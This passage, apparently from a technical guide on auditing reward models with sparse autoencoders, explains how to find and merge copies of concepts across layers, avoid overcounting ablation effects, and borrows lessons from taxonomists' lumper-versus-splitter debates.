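The auditor should record three more numbers. The average count of these latents active on one answer separates exclusive children, of which only one is usually active, from co-firing parts. The share of the full effect that disappears when the auditor ablates all the latents together shows how much of the concept the dictionary has captured. The share of answers without the concept on which any of the latents fires shows how far they mix it with something else. These invented figures for web addresses show what the record might look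 like:

| Dictionary size | Effective number of latents | Active on one answer | Share of the effect removed | Firing without an address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 55% | 30% |
| 16,384 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 85% | 4% |
| 65,536 | 9.0 | 2.3 | 88% | 3% |

The smallest dictionary has almost a single latent for web addresses, but that latent often fires on other things and misses nearly half of the penalty. The largest dictionary captures little more of the penalty than the middle one and spreads it over nine latents. An auditor asking about web addresses in general would choose the middle dictionary, with 16,384 latents. The largest would be better for studying kinds of sites, and the middle one could help identify which latents in the largest belong together.

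If the best size differs between known concepts, the auditor can keep two dictionaries and use each for the questions it suits. The counts don't measure whether a person would recognize the concept from its latents, so that has to be tested with auditors. If the share of the effect removed is low at every size, the cause is probably something other than dictionary size, such as copies of the concept at other layers.

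## Finding copies of a concept across layers

An auditor who trains SAEs at several layers of a reward model, as Riggs and Brinkmann did at six, will find some concepts more than once. Copies fill the top of a ranking, and adding up their effects exaggerates the concept's importance. But the network may have computed one apparent copy from another, so the auditor has to find the matching latents and then work out how they are related.

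### Why copies arise

Layer $\ell$ of a transformer updates the residual stream by adding the output of its attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and of its feedforward block (MLP), which processes each token separately:

$$a^{(\ell)}=a^{(\ell-1)}+u_{\text{att}}^{(\ell)}+u_{\text{mlp}}^{(\ell)} .$$

Layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a direction that layer 5 adds for a web address is still there at layers 8, 12 and 16, unless a layer in between adds its opposite. Developers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so each SAE has to learn the same direction again.

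*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two concepts are present at five consecutive layers, and a third, which the network computes from them, is present at the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs would learn a copy of each concept at every layer where it is present, so they would need $5+5+3=13$ latents for these three concepts.

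*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* found copies like these in GPT-2 Small. A latent for "panic" appeared at each layer from 0 to 5, and its correlation with its counterpart in the next layer was always between 0.96 and 0.99. The automatic descriptions varied more than the latents did, with one mentioning panic and anxiety and another "a sense of urgency or crisis". But with a correlation cutoff of 0.95, more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the next, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. These latents didn't seem to be in the next SAE's reconstruction error either, so the network may have dropped them, split them or merged them with others.

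Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that activation vectors at adjacent layers resemble each other, and more so in larger models. They trained one SAE on the activations of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. For a single token, a latent was often active at only one layer, which differed from token to token, although the researchers had expected it to switch on at some layer and stay on. A concept whose direction changes between layers would produce this pattern, because each latent has only one direction. But the pattern remained when they first transformed the activations to make them more similar across layers, so this explanation may be incomplete.

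### Carried, transformed and newly computed concepts

The network may carry a concept forward unchanged, as it does with "panic". It may also transform the concept gradually, changing its direction or the cases it covers. In GPT-2 Small, a layer-2 latent fired on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 specialized in court evidence. Or the network may compute a new concept from earlier ones. A layer-2 latent for Estonia fired almost only when two layer-1 latents fired, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

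Two measures from the same study help separate these cases. Sufficiency is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does. If both are close to 1, the latents fire on nearly the same tokens and may be copies. If the earlier latent fires on 1,000 tokens and the later one fires on 250 of these and nowhere else, necessity is 1 but sufficiency is only 0.25, so the later latent is narrower. Neither measure shows that one latent causes the other to fire. In the study's ablations, correlation between latents only weakly predicted the causal effect.

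Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, infer a latent's origin from decoder directions. They compare it with the latents of three other SAEs, trained on the previous layer's residual stream, on the MLP's output and on the attention block's output. For each SAE they record the highest cosine similarity, and then apply these rules:

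| Best match in the previous residual stream | Best match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried forward unchanged |
| High | High | Transformed by this layer |
| Low | High | Newly computed at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by direction |

The cutoff for a high similarity score depends on the layer. To check the rules on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers recorded which of a latent's three best matches were active when it was, and grouped latents by the result. In most comparisons, the similarity scores differed between groups, as the rules predict. After layer 18 of 26, more latents came from the previous residual stream alone and fewer came from the MLP.

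They also subtracted an earlier latent's contribution at one token and checked whether the later latent switched off. It did so much more often when they subtracted the most similar earlier latent than when they subtracted one chosen at random from the five most similar. This is evidence of a causal link, but not that the two latents are copies, because subtracting the earlier latent would also switch off a latent for a different concept that the network computes from it.

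Comparing decoder directions misses many of these links. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a latent in the residual stream after layer 7 and a latent in the next MLP's output together predicted a latent in the residual stream after layer 8. They ablated the MLP latent and counted an effect as strong if the later latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Of the 38,125 combinations with a strong effect, 88.0% had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between the later latent and both of the others. Among the 30,000 top-ranked combinations in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, the share was 53.6%. High similarity to the MLP latent was still informative, since 70.2% of the Pythia-160M combinations with a similarity of at least 0.7 had a strong effect.

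One step in Droste and colleagues' method tests more directly whether the network carried a concept forward. They encode the residual stream twice with the later layer's SAE, once as it is and once after subtracting the MLP's output. For example, if a latent for web addresses falls only from 2.0 to 1.9 after the subtraction, the information was already in the residual stream before the MLP, but if it falls to 0.1, the MLP computed most of it. An auditor would have to repeat the test for the attention block, which can bring in the concept from another token.

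### Matching latents between layers

Using ablation to compare every latent at one layer with every latent at another would take too much compute, so researchers have developed faster ways to find likely matches, which an auditor can then test.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, treat the problem as one of reordering. If two layers have the same concepts but their SAEs list them in different orders, some permutation $\pi$ should line them up. In its simplest form, their method, SAE Match, chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity:

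$$\max_{\pi}\sum_i d_i^{A}\cdot d_{\pi(i)}^{B},$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the decoder directions at layers $A$ and $B$. A standard algorithm for assignment problems finds the pairing without running the network on any text. The SAEs they used have a threshold for each latent, below which it stays off. Since activation vectors grow longer at later layers and the thresholds grow with them, the researchers first multiply each decoder direction by its latent's threshold. This improved the matches.

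The one-to-one rule can prevent a latent from being paired with its most similar counterpart. Suppose latent $A_1$ has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to $B_1$ and $B_2$, while $A_2$ has similarities of 0.85 and 0.1. Both are most similar to $B_1$, but the highest total similarity is $0.8+0.85=1.65$, so the method pairs $A_1$ with $B_2$ and $A_2$ with $B_1$. Likewise, if a concept has one latent at layer 8 and three at layer 12, the method has to pair two of the three with other layer 8 latents. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some latents do not match one to one.

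Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on Gemma 2 by having a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents. Hardly any pairs had the same meaning before layer 10, but more did afterward. When they started from layer 10, 12 or 20, the similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. The failure at early layers may have come partly from the SAEs, whose average number of active latents was 141 at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar averages, one layer's latents reconstructed the next layer's activations better. An auditor should therefore choose SAEs with similar averages across layers as well as across dictionary sizes.

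In feature flow, Laptev and colleagues match each latent at the later layer to the earlier latent with the highest cosine similarity. The matches need not be one-to-one, so three latents at layer 12 can all match the same one at layer 8. For distant layers, the researchers match adjacent layers and chain the results into a graph.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* compares latents by the tokens on which they fire. For each latent, the method takes the tokens with the highest activations and weights each by its share of the total activation. It then looks up the network's activation vectors at those tokens, using the same layer for both latents so that their distributions share one space even though their SAEs read different layers. The method matches each latent to the one with the closest distribution, measured by how much weight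 must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a layer-8 latent puts half its weight on token 1 and half on token 2, and a layer-12 latent puts half on token 1 and half on token 3. Matching the first latent to the second only requires moving half the weight, from token 2 to token 3. If tokens 2 and 3 are both "https" in similar sentences, their activation vectors are close, so the latents are close too. This means the method can match latents whose top tokens don't overlap.

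The paper also proves that sampling error cannot change a match if the best candidate is closer than the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most that sampling error can change any distance. With distances of 1.0 and 1.3, the match is guaranteed for $\varepsilon=0.1$ but not for $\varepsilon=0.2$. An auditor could use this rule to leave doubtful latents unmatched.

The paper compared the methods on 100 sampled pairs of latents for each combination of layers. A language model described both latents in each pair and judged whether they were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs it judged similar.

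| Model and layers | Semantic optimal transport | Feature flow | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |

Semantic optimal transport has a large advantage on Gemma-2-2B, but on GPT-2 it is barely better than feature flow. The GPT-2 SAEs read the residual stream, while the Gemma SAEs read MLP outputs, which are not a running sum, so there is less reason to expect a concept to have the same direction at two layers. For SAEs on the residual stream of a reward model, comparing decoder directions may be good enough between adjacent layers, but every method was wrong most of the time between distant layers.

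The test also favors semantic optimal transport because the language model described each latent using the tokens that activate it, and the method uses the same information. A more independent test replaced latents with their matches and measured how well the model they came from still predicted text. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the loss was 2.748 with matches from either semantic optimal transport or feature flow.

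Chaining adjacent matches can be less accurate than matching distant layers directly. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, chained feature flow was 7.8% accurate, while direct matching was 20.0% accurate. Errors accumulate at each step. If each of the six steps were right 66.2% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right about 8% of the time.

None of these methods uses the reward model's score, so they can only propose candidates for the auditor to test by co-activation and ablation.

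### Learning one dictionary for several layers

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for several layers. Lindsey and colleagues give each latent one activation, computed from all the layers together, and a separate decoder direction for each layer:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell w_i^{(\ell)}\cdot a^{(\ell)}+c_i\Big),\qquad \hat a^{(\ell)}=b^{(\ell)}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{(\ell)} .$$

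Training minimizes the reconstruction error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_\ell\big\|a^{(\ell)}-\hat a^{(\ell)}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_\ell\big\|d_i^{(\ell)}\big\| .$$

A latent can thus represent a concept whose direction changes between layers, as long as the concept is active on the same inputs at each layer. The penalty does not favor sharing one latent across layers. Three separate latents, each with an activation of 1 and a decoder direction of length 1 at its own layer, incur a total penalty of $3\lambda$, and so does one latent that covers all three layers. But the shared latent leaves two others free to represent something else. Lindsey and colleagues also describe a penalty that uses the length of a latent's decoder directions joined into one vector. This reduces the shared latent's penalty to $\sqrt3\,\lambda$, or about $1.73\lambda$, which favors sharing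 but makes concepts specific to one layer harder to find.

One study compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer language model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which suggests that the separate SAEs contained many copies of the same concepts. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach a given loss. Most of its latents were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading gradually. Their decoder directions were more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still changed substantially, even where the latents remained strong. An auditor who looks for copies by comparing directions alone will therefore miss some.

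Crosscoders can also help identify newly computed concepts. Lindsey and colleagues trained one to read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, only in the output, or in both. One of the output-only latents fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "particular", and its strongest inputs were latents for individual words like these. These results are preliminary, and the researchers did not systematically test whether people can interpret crosscoder latents.

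In another variant, each latent reads a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. If a latent reads layer 1 and its concept affects the output at layer 10, an auditor can attribute the effect to layer 1 without tracing it through the layers in between. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this simpler account may differ from what the network does.

### Massive activations

Crosscoder latents may not recur across training runs, and those that seem most important can be the least reliable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) attributes this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. In the middle layers of the language models studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

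An SAE can reconstruct this direction in many equivalent ways. Let $v$ be PC1 and let $u$ be a perpendicular direction of the same length. Two latents pointing along $v+u$ and $v-u$, with equal activations, add up to a multiple of $v$. Another training run might use $v+w$ and $v-w$, where $w$ has the same length and is perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. The reconstructions are equally good, but $v+u$ and $v+w$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.7 would not match them. These latents also look important under ablation, because removing $v+u$ leaves the other latent's $-u$ uncancelled, which disturbs the network. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important SAE latents had no match in another run.

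Delisle and Tan found the same problem in crosscoders that read layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the reconstruction and counted how many had a match in another run.

| Crosscoder for layers 12 and 16 | Top 50 latents with a match | All latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.7% | 72.7% |
| With PC1 removed from each layer's activations | 93.0% | 71.8% |

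In the second version, the researchers subtract PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction, so it bypasses the crosscoder. Doing the same with a random direction left the share of the top 50 latents with matches at 3.3%. A crosscoder given two identical copies of layer 12 also had matches for only 2.7% of its top latents, so the problem doesn't come from comparing different layers. With the bypass, that share rose to 91.3%.

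These crosscoders used TopK, which limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate. The original design also penalizes strength, so a latent along $v$ incurs a smaller penalty than a pair that partly cancels. In ordinary SAEs with such a penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents had a match. Delisle and Tan did not run this comparison for crosscoders and did not test reward models.

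An auditor can check for the problem by measuring PC1's share of the variance at each layer. In Pythia-1.4B, that share was 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer, where 96% of the top SAE latents already had a match. An SAE near the reward head might therefore be less affected. For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan recommend excluding from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This excluded less than 4% of the latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. In a reward model, a concept that affects the score might lie partly along PC1, so the auditor should inspect the excluded latents before discarding them.

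### Counting one penalty three times

An auditor who adds up the effects of matched latents can overcount, even when the matches are correct. Suppose layer 5 of a reward model adds a direction $g$ for web addresses, no later layer uses or changes it, and the reward head subtracts 0.6 points for it. SAEs at layers 8, 12 and 16 each have a latent for $g$. Ablating any one of these latents removes $g$ from that layer onward and raises the score by 0.6. The three effects add up to 1.8 points, but ablating all three latents together raises the score by only 0.6, because the layer-8 ablation leaves no $g$ for the later ones to remove.

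For this to work, the auditor must recompute the later latents' activations after the ablation at layer 8. Subtracting the activations recorded in the original run would remove $g$ three times, leaving $-2g$ in the residual stream and raising the score by 1.8. This error would make the inflated sum look correct. A crosscoder latent that reads all the layers has a similar problem, because the auditor can't recompute its activation partway through a run. Subtracting its contribution at one layer at a time is safer.

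To compare the effects, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in score from ablating latent $i$ alone and $\Delta_G$ the change from ablating every latent in the set $G$ together. The joint-effect ratio is

$$R(G)=\frac{\Delta_G}{\sum_{i\in G}\Delta_i}.$$

In the example, $R=0.6/1.8=1/3$. In general, $n$ copies with equal effects give $R=1/n$, and latents whose effects add up give $R=1$. If some effects are positive and others negative, the denominator can be close to zero, so the ratio is useful only for latents that move the score in the same direction.

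A ratio below 1 does not prove that latents are copies. Suppose the reward model uses a layer-8 latent for web addresses to compute a layer-12 latent for advertising, which lowers the score by 0.6. If the layer-8 latent affects the score only through the layer-12 latent, ablating either or both raises the score by 0.6. The ratio is then 1/2, the same as for two copies. This kind of dependence appears to be common. In a smaller experiment on Pythia-160M, Droste and colleagues ablated the residual-stream latents in the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, and in 91.9% of those pairs the MLP latent changed by at least two standard deviations.

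The next table compares the ratio in several invented cases.

| Relationship | Separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one concept | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/3 |
| Three concepts with additive effects | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| One latent acts entirely through another | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| A penalty applies only if two concepts occur together | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
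| Either latent is nearly enough for the whole penalty | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |

The auditor needs answers that distinguish copies of a latent from a latent that acts through another. For example, an advertisement without a web address should activate the advertising latent but not a copy of the address latent. Encoding the layer-12 activation without the outputs of the blocks in between would also help, because a copy would stay active while a newly computed latent would mostly switch off.

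Copies can have unequal effects. If layers 9 to 11 had already used the address to produce 0.2 points of the penalty, ablating the layer-12 or layer-16 latent would recover only the other 0.4. The separate effects would then be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the ratio would be 0.43. In either case, the auditor should report the joint effect of 0.6 as the penalty for a web address.

### When to keep layers apart

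Copies of a concept belong in one group in a list of what the reward model rewards and penalizes, whatever merging rule the auditor uses. Working at a single layer would avoid the copies, but it could miss concepts that the network has already used and dropped, or has not yet computed, by that layer.

Auditors should keep newly computed concepts separate from the concepts they were computed from. An auditor who merged the advertising latent with the address latent would conclude that the reward model penalizes links, and might not test advertisements without links.

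Copies should also stay separate if the network uses them differently. Suppose layers 9 to 16 use a web address to lower the score by 0.8 points, and later layers use the same direction to raise it by 0.2 because links can be citations. Ablating the layer-8 latent raises the score by 0.6, while ablating the layer-16 latent lowers it by 0.2. A single entry for "web address" would give the correct total of −0.6 but hide that later layers raise the score for links.

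An auditor who wants to change the reward model, or to find out where it computes a penalty, needs the results for each layer even when the latents are exact copies. For example, removing the address direction at layer 16 would leave the 0.8-point penalty in place.

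## What taxonomists learned from disputes between lumpers and splitters

Biologists have argued for almost two centuries about when two similar groups of organisms are one species. Taxonomists, who classify and name organisms, call colleagues who tend to merge similar forms lumpers and those who tend to separate them splitters. An auditor deciding whether to merge latents can learn from taxonomists' arguments, their measurements of how much the choice matters, and some of their working habits.

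### Where the terms come from

Reference works have long credited the terms "lumper" and "splitter" to Darwin's letter of August 1, 1857, to the botanist J. D. Hooker, in which he wrote, "It is good to have hair-splitters & lumpers". Darwin was tabulating the varieties (named forms within a species) that botanists had recorded in genera of different sizes. He thought the results supported the idea that varieties are only small species, and he asked Hooker for more regional plant lists with the varieties marked.

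Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE) found earlier uses of the terms. NCSE's *Whence Lumpers and Splitters?* quotes an 1845 article in which the naturalist Edward Newman mentions both "hair-splitting" and "lumping". It also quotes an 1855 letter to Darwin from the botanist Hewett Watson, who estimated that Hooker would reduce the world's vascular plants to 60,000 species or fewer, while Alexis Jordan, a splitter, would raise the number to 300,000.

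The paleontologist George Gaylord Simpson brought the terms to a wider audience. In *The principles of classification and a classification of mammals* (1945), he repeated the jokes that critics told about each side. Critics said that splitters put two animals in different genera if they can tell them apart and in different species if they can't, and that lumpers call any carnivore a cat if it is neither a dog nor a bear.

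By 1969 the dispute had reached medicine. McKusick, in *On Lumpers and Splitters, or the Nosology of Genetic Disease*, argued that geneticists should lump when one faulty gene produces many signs and split when different genes produce the same sign. For example, physicians described an inherited disorder of several glands in 1954 and a syndrome of ulcers with pancreatic tumors in 1955, and later recognized the two as one disease. McKusick blamed such mistakes on specialists concentrating on the signs within their own fields.

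Inherited deafness is a case for splitting. In its recessive forms, a child is deaf only if both copies of a particular gene are faulty. McKusick describes a deaf Amish person who married a deaf Mennonite and had three children, all with normal hearing. The parents' deafness therefore probably came from different genes, with each parent passing on a working copy of the gene that was faulty in the other.

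Both situations occur in reward models. The latents for "https", "://" and ".com" are like signs that different specialists recorded separately, and an auditor should lump them if they all respond to the same web address. A drop in the score is more like deafness, because different concepts can cause drops of the same size.

### The case for each side

Splitters argue that their mistakes are easier to correct. Conchologists of America's *Lumping and splitting*, written for shell collectors, points out that recombining an over-split species is much easier than separating wrongly lumped ones. A later editor can merge database records for two kinds of shell listed separately, but if both were listed under one name, the editor may have to go back to the specimens to find out which record belongs to which.

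Lumpers reply that a name is useful only if people can apply it. A botanist writing for the New York Botanical Garden (2013) holds that non-botanists should also be able to see the differences that separate species. According to the history article *Lumpers and splitters*, Hooker thought splitters hindered his search for general laws of plant distribution by producing redundant names for every variety.

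Fern specialists recently had the same argument about genera. In 2014, Maarten Christenhusz and Mark Chase recognized about 212 genera of ferns, and a 2016 classification recognized 319. Defenders of the larger number said it reflected new collections and a better ability to tell ferns apart. Christenhusz and Chase objected that many of the smaller genera have few if any features to recognize them by, and that frequent splitting makes names unstable.

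Lumpers and splitters also start from different defaults. According to Lancaster University's *Lumping (versus splitting)*, lumpers treat two things as the same unless there is a convincing reason to divide them, while splitters treat them as different unless there is a convincing reason to unite them. The default matters most when evidence is scarce, as when a latent fires on only a handful of answers.

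An auditor can accept both the splitters' argument about keeping records and the lumpers' argument about using them. The audit's data files can keep every latent separate, while the list that a person reads shows groups.

### What a species is and how to recognize one

Taxonomists also disagree because they define species differently. Under the biological species concept, two populations are separate species if they can't interbreed. Under the ecological concept, they must occupy different niches. One version of the phylogenetic concept requires only diagnosability, a consistent difference by which a taxonomist can tell them apart. *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences* (De Queiroz, 2005) cites a list of 24 named concepts. Biologists had proposed a third of them in the ten years before the list appeared.

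De Queiroz explains why these concepts lead to different counts. When a population divides in two, the halves acquire differences at different times and in no fixed order. Suppose two populations of lizards develop a consistent color difference after 20,000 years, occupy separate niches after 100,000 and can no longer interbreed after a million. A taxonomist who examines them after 50,000 years will count two species by color but only one by niche or interbreeding. Taxonomists will disagree about the count only between the first and last of these changes, a period de Queiroz calls a gray zone.

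De Queiroz (2007), in *Species Concepts and Species Delimitation*, attributes half a century of controversy to confusing what species are with where their boundaries lie. He separates the definition of a species from the evidence for it. All the modern concepts, he argues, treat a species as a segment of a lineage, a population extended through time. His only requirement is that the lineage evolve separately from others. Color, niche and interbreeding count as evidence of whether two lineages are separate, and the more kinds of evidence there are, the better.

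De Queiroz accepts some odd consequences of this view. Two lineages can be different species even if nobody can tell them apart, and two species can later fuse into one. The view also leaves open how separate two lineages must be when they still exchange some genes. Some biologists doubt that there is a fact to discover and regard the species rank as a cutoff that people agree on for convenience.

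The tests for comparing latents conflict in much the same way, so the number of concepts an auditor counts depends on which test they use to define a concept. The auditor can instead treat directions, activations, effects and descriptions as evidence about whether two latents represent the same concept.

### How much splitting changes the count

In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) measured how the definition of a species affects species counts. They collected published cases in which taxonomists had classified the same organisms under both a phylogenetic concept and another one. The phylogenetic classifications had 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. If the total number of organisms stays the same, the average population is about a third smaller, so more species may appear endangered without any actual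 decline. The 48% figure could be somewhat high if taxonomists are more likely to publish a revision that changes the count.

Isaac and colleagues used the term "taxonomic inflation" for increases in species numbers that come mainly from promoting known subspecies to species rather than from discovering new organisms. A larger dictionary can lengthen an audit's list of reward-relevant latents in the same way, even though the reward model has not changed.

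Genetic data have made over-splitting easier. Many studies use the multispecies coalescent, a statistical model that traces copies of a gene in different organisms back to their common ancestors. It assumes that groups stop exchanging genes once they separate. The program BPP uses this model to calculate the probability of different divisions into species.

Sukumaran and Knowles (2017), in *Multispecies Coalescent Species Delimitation*, tested BPP on simulated organisms whose populations separated first and only sometimes became species later. BPP detected the separate populations but could not tell which were species. Sukumaran and Knowles suggest "multipopulation coalescent" as a better name for the model. According to *Phylogenetics in space*, a later study of real organisms also found that coalescent methods over-split species with wide ranges.

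In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods*, for example, two coalescent programs fully supported dividing giraffes into three species, but they also fully supported dividing them into five, which another program favored. Only two of the five had mutations that distinguished them from all other giraffes. The other three had no such mutation in any of the 21 stretches of DNA compared, and the researchers concluded that these populations had never been completely isolated.

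### Replies to the over-splitting studies

In *The Spectre of Too Many Species*, Leaché, Zhu and colleagues (2019) agree that BPP can over-split but object to the simulation. When a simulated population became a species, nothing about its DNA changed, so no DNA-based method could have detected the event. The simulation could also produce a new species within ten generations of a split, which no taxonomist would accept.

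Similarly, an SAE may have separate latents for news links and shop links even if the reward model scores them the same way. The reward model's activations carry information about the score, but the usual training objective for an SAE does not use the score.

Leaché and colleagues also explain why more data can make over-splitting worse. Suppose two populations still exchange migrants. A model with one species is then wrong because it ignores the partial separation, and a model with two isolated species is wrong because it ignores the migrants. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the distances of these models from the truth, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence for each locus (a stretch of DNA). With $L$ loci, and ignoring terms that grow more slowly, the log odds in favor of two species are about

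$$L\,(D_1-D_2).$$

If the two-species model is even slightly less wrong than the one-species model, then given enough loci it will look almost certain. With an average log-likelihood difference of 0.0001 per locus, the odds in its favor are about 1.1 to 1 for 1,000 loci and 22,000 to 1 for 100,000.

To check which model is less wrong, Leaché and colleagues simulated two populations that exchanged ten migrants in each direction every generation. They consider this enough migration to make the populations one species under any definition. When they fitted the two-species model to as many as 200,000 loci, the estimated time since separation settled at about 0.00034 mutations per site instead of zero. This was only a thirtieth of the true value, but it was enough for the comparison to favor the two-species model as the number of loci grew.

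An auditor with enough answers will run into the same problem. Suppose one latent lowers the score by 0.60 points and another by 0.59, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers. With 20,000 answers for each latent, the difference is statistically significant but hardly justifies keeping the two latents separate. The auditor should decide how large a difference would matter before testing for one.

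The genealogical divergence index (gdi) measures the size of a separation rather than the evidence that there is one. Take two copies of a gene from population A and trace them back in time. The index is the probability that they reach a common ancestor before reaching the time when A separated from B:

$$\mathrm{gdi}=1-e^{-2\tau/\theta}=1-e^{-T/(2N)} .$$

Here $\tau$ is the time since separation and $\theta$ is a measure of population size, both measured in mutations per site. The second form uses the number of generations $T$ and the effective population size $N$. Biologists usually treat populations with an index below 0.2 as one species and those with an index above 0.7 as two. With the fitted separation of 0.00034 and the simulation's $\theta$ of 0.01, the index is about 0.07, so the populations count as one species no matter how many loci the researchers use.

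Index values between 0.2 and 0.7 are ambiguous, and a population of 10,000 stays in that range from about 4,500 to 24,000 generations after the separation. The index also depends on which population the biologist starts from. After 5,000 generations, it is 0.92 for an island population of 1,000 and 0.12 for a mainland population of 20,000, so the two look like separate species only when the biologist starts from the island population. Matches between narrow and broad latents can also depend on which latent the comparison starts from.

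For populations that live in different places, Leaché and colleagues recommend using BPP to estimate separation times and population sizes, then applying a criterion such as the gdi. They consider BPP's direct comparison of models more useful for finding hidden species that live side by side. *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation* instead models how populations become species. Its method can distinguish populations from species under a reasonable range of conditions, but the paper warns against multispecies coalescent results based on genetic data alone.

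An ambiguous zone might be more useful than a single cutoff for deciding which latents to merge. An auditor could merge pairs with very similar activations and effects, keep clearly different pairs separate, and mark the rest as undecided until there are better answers to test them on.

### Practices an auditor can borrow

Integrative taxonomy combines evidence from anatomy, ecology, geography and DNA. *The Warps and Wefts of a Polyploidy Complex* traces this approach partly to de Queiroz's view that such properties are evidence for species rather than definitions of them. The kinds of evidence have to be independent. Animals inherit mitochondrial DNA only from their mothers, so if females stay near their birthplace, this DNA may show two groups even when males carry other genes between them. De Queiroz therefore advises checking genes that do not come only from the mother.

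For example, earlier researchers had identified an Atlantic and a Gulf lineage of the eastern indigo snake and proposed that they were two species. *Taxonomic and conservation implications of population genetic admixture* tested this with new data from nuclear DNA, which comes from both parents. The researchers predicted that if there were two species, the nuclear DNA would show the same two groups with little or no mixing. Instead, they found mixing between the groups, a conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear DNA, and signs that males travel farther than females.

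An auditor who compares the descriptions of two latents and then their co-activation is also using mostly the same evidence twice. Editing an answer to add or remove the concept gives more independent evidence. As in the snake study, the auditor should write down beforehand what would count against a merge.

When taxonomists name a species, they choose a type specimen, a preserved organism to which the name permanently belongs. If someone later divides the species, the part that includes the type specimen keeps the name. An auditor could similarly attach the name "contains a web address" to a fixed set of answers and copies of them with the addresses removed. Retraining the SAE changes how the latents are numbered, but the auditor can use the same answers to find which new latents belong under the old name.

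McKusick describes a medical version of this practice. Once a laboratory test has confirmed the cause of a disease in some patients, physicians can count how often each sign occurs among them and compare new cases with those frequencies. The same method works for latents. If a latent fires on 80% of the reference answers with an address and 2% of those without, the odds that an answer contains an address rise 40-fold when the latent fires.

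Choosing reference cases by the signs under study would be circular. McKusick preferred to study large families in which all the patients almost certainly had the same gene, because these families also included unusual and mild cases. Among 62 cases of one form of dwarfism in the Amish of Lancaster County, a third of the patients died before six months of age. The scattered cases in medical journals could not show this because they were not a representative sample. An auditor should therefore pick reference answers by searching or editing the text, because picking answers on which the suspected latents already fire would leave out any addresses that those latents miss.

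McKusick also warns against naming a disease after one of its signs. "Arachnodactyly", or spider fingers, is a poor name for Marfan syndrome because some patients don't have it and some people with other conditions do. For the same reason, "slash after .com" would be a poor name for a group of web-address latents.

When taxonomists merge species, they usually keep the oldest name and list the others under it as synonyms, so the merge can be reversed. An auditor could do the same by recording which latents they merged, which SAE and layer each came from, the evidence for merging them, and the effect each had alone. If the record shows only that a group lowers the score by 0.5 points, nobody can tell whether the group contains one latent with that effect or two with effects of −0.9 and +0.4.

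Finally, taxonomists use several ranks, such as genus, species and subspecies, so they don't have to express every degree of similarity with one cut. Darwin could count varieties because some plant lists recorded them beneath the species. This invented example shows how ranks might work in an audit, assuming that no answer contains more than one of the narrow concepts:

| Rank | Concept | Share of answers | Average change in score |
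|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Refers to an outside source | 10% | −0.54 |
| Middle | Names a book or article | 4% | +0.30 |
| Middle | Contains a web address | 6% | −1.10 |
| Narrow | Links to a shop | 2.4% | −1.20 |
| Narrow | Links to a news site | 2.4% | −1.20 |
| Narrow | Links to an encyclopedia | 1.2% | −0.70 |

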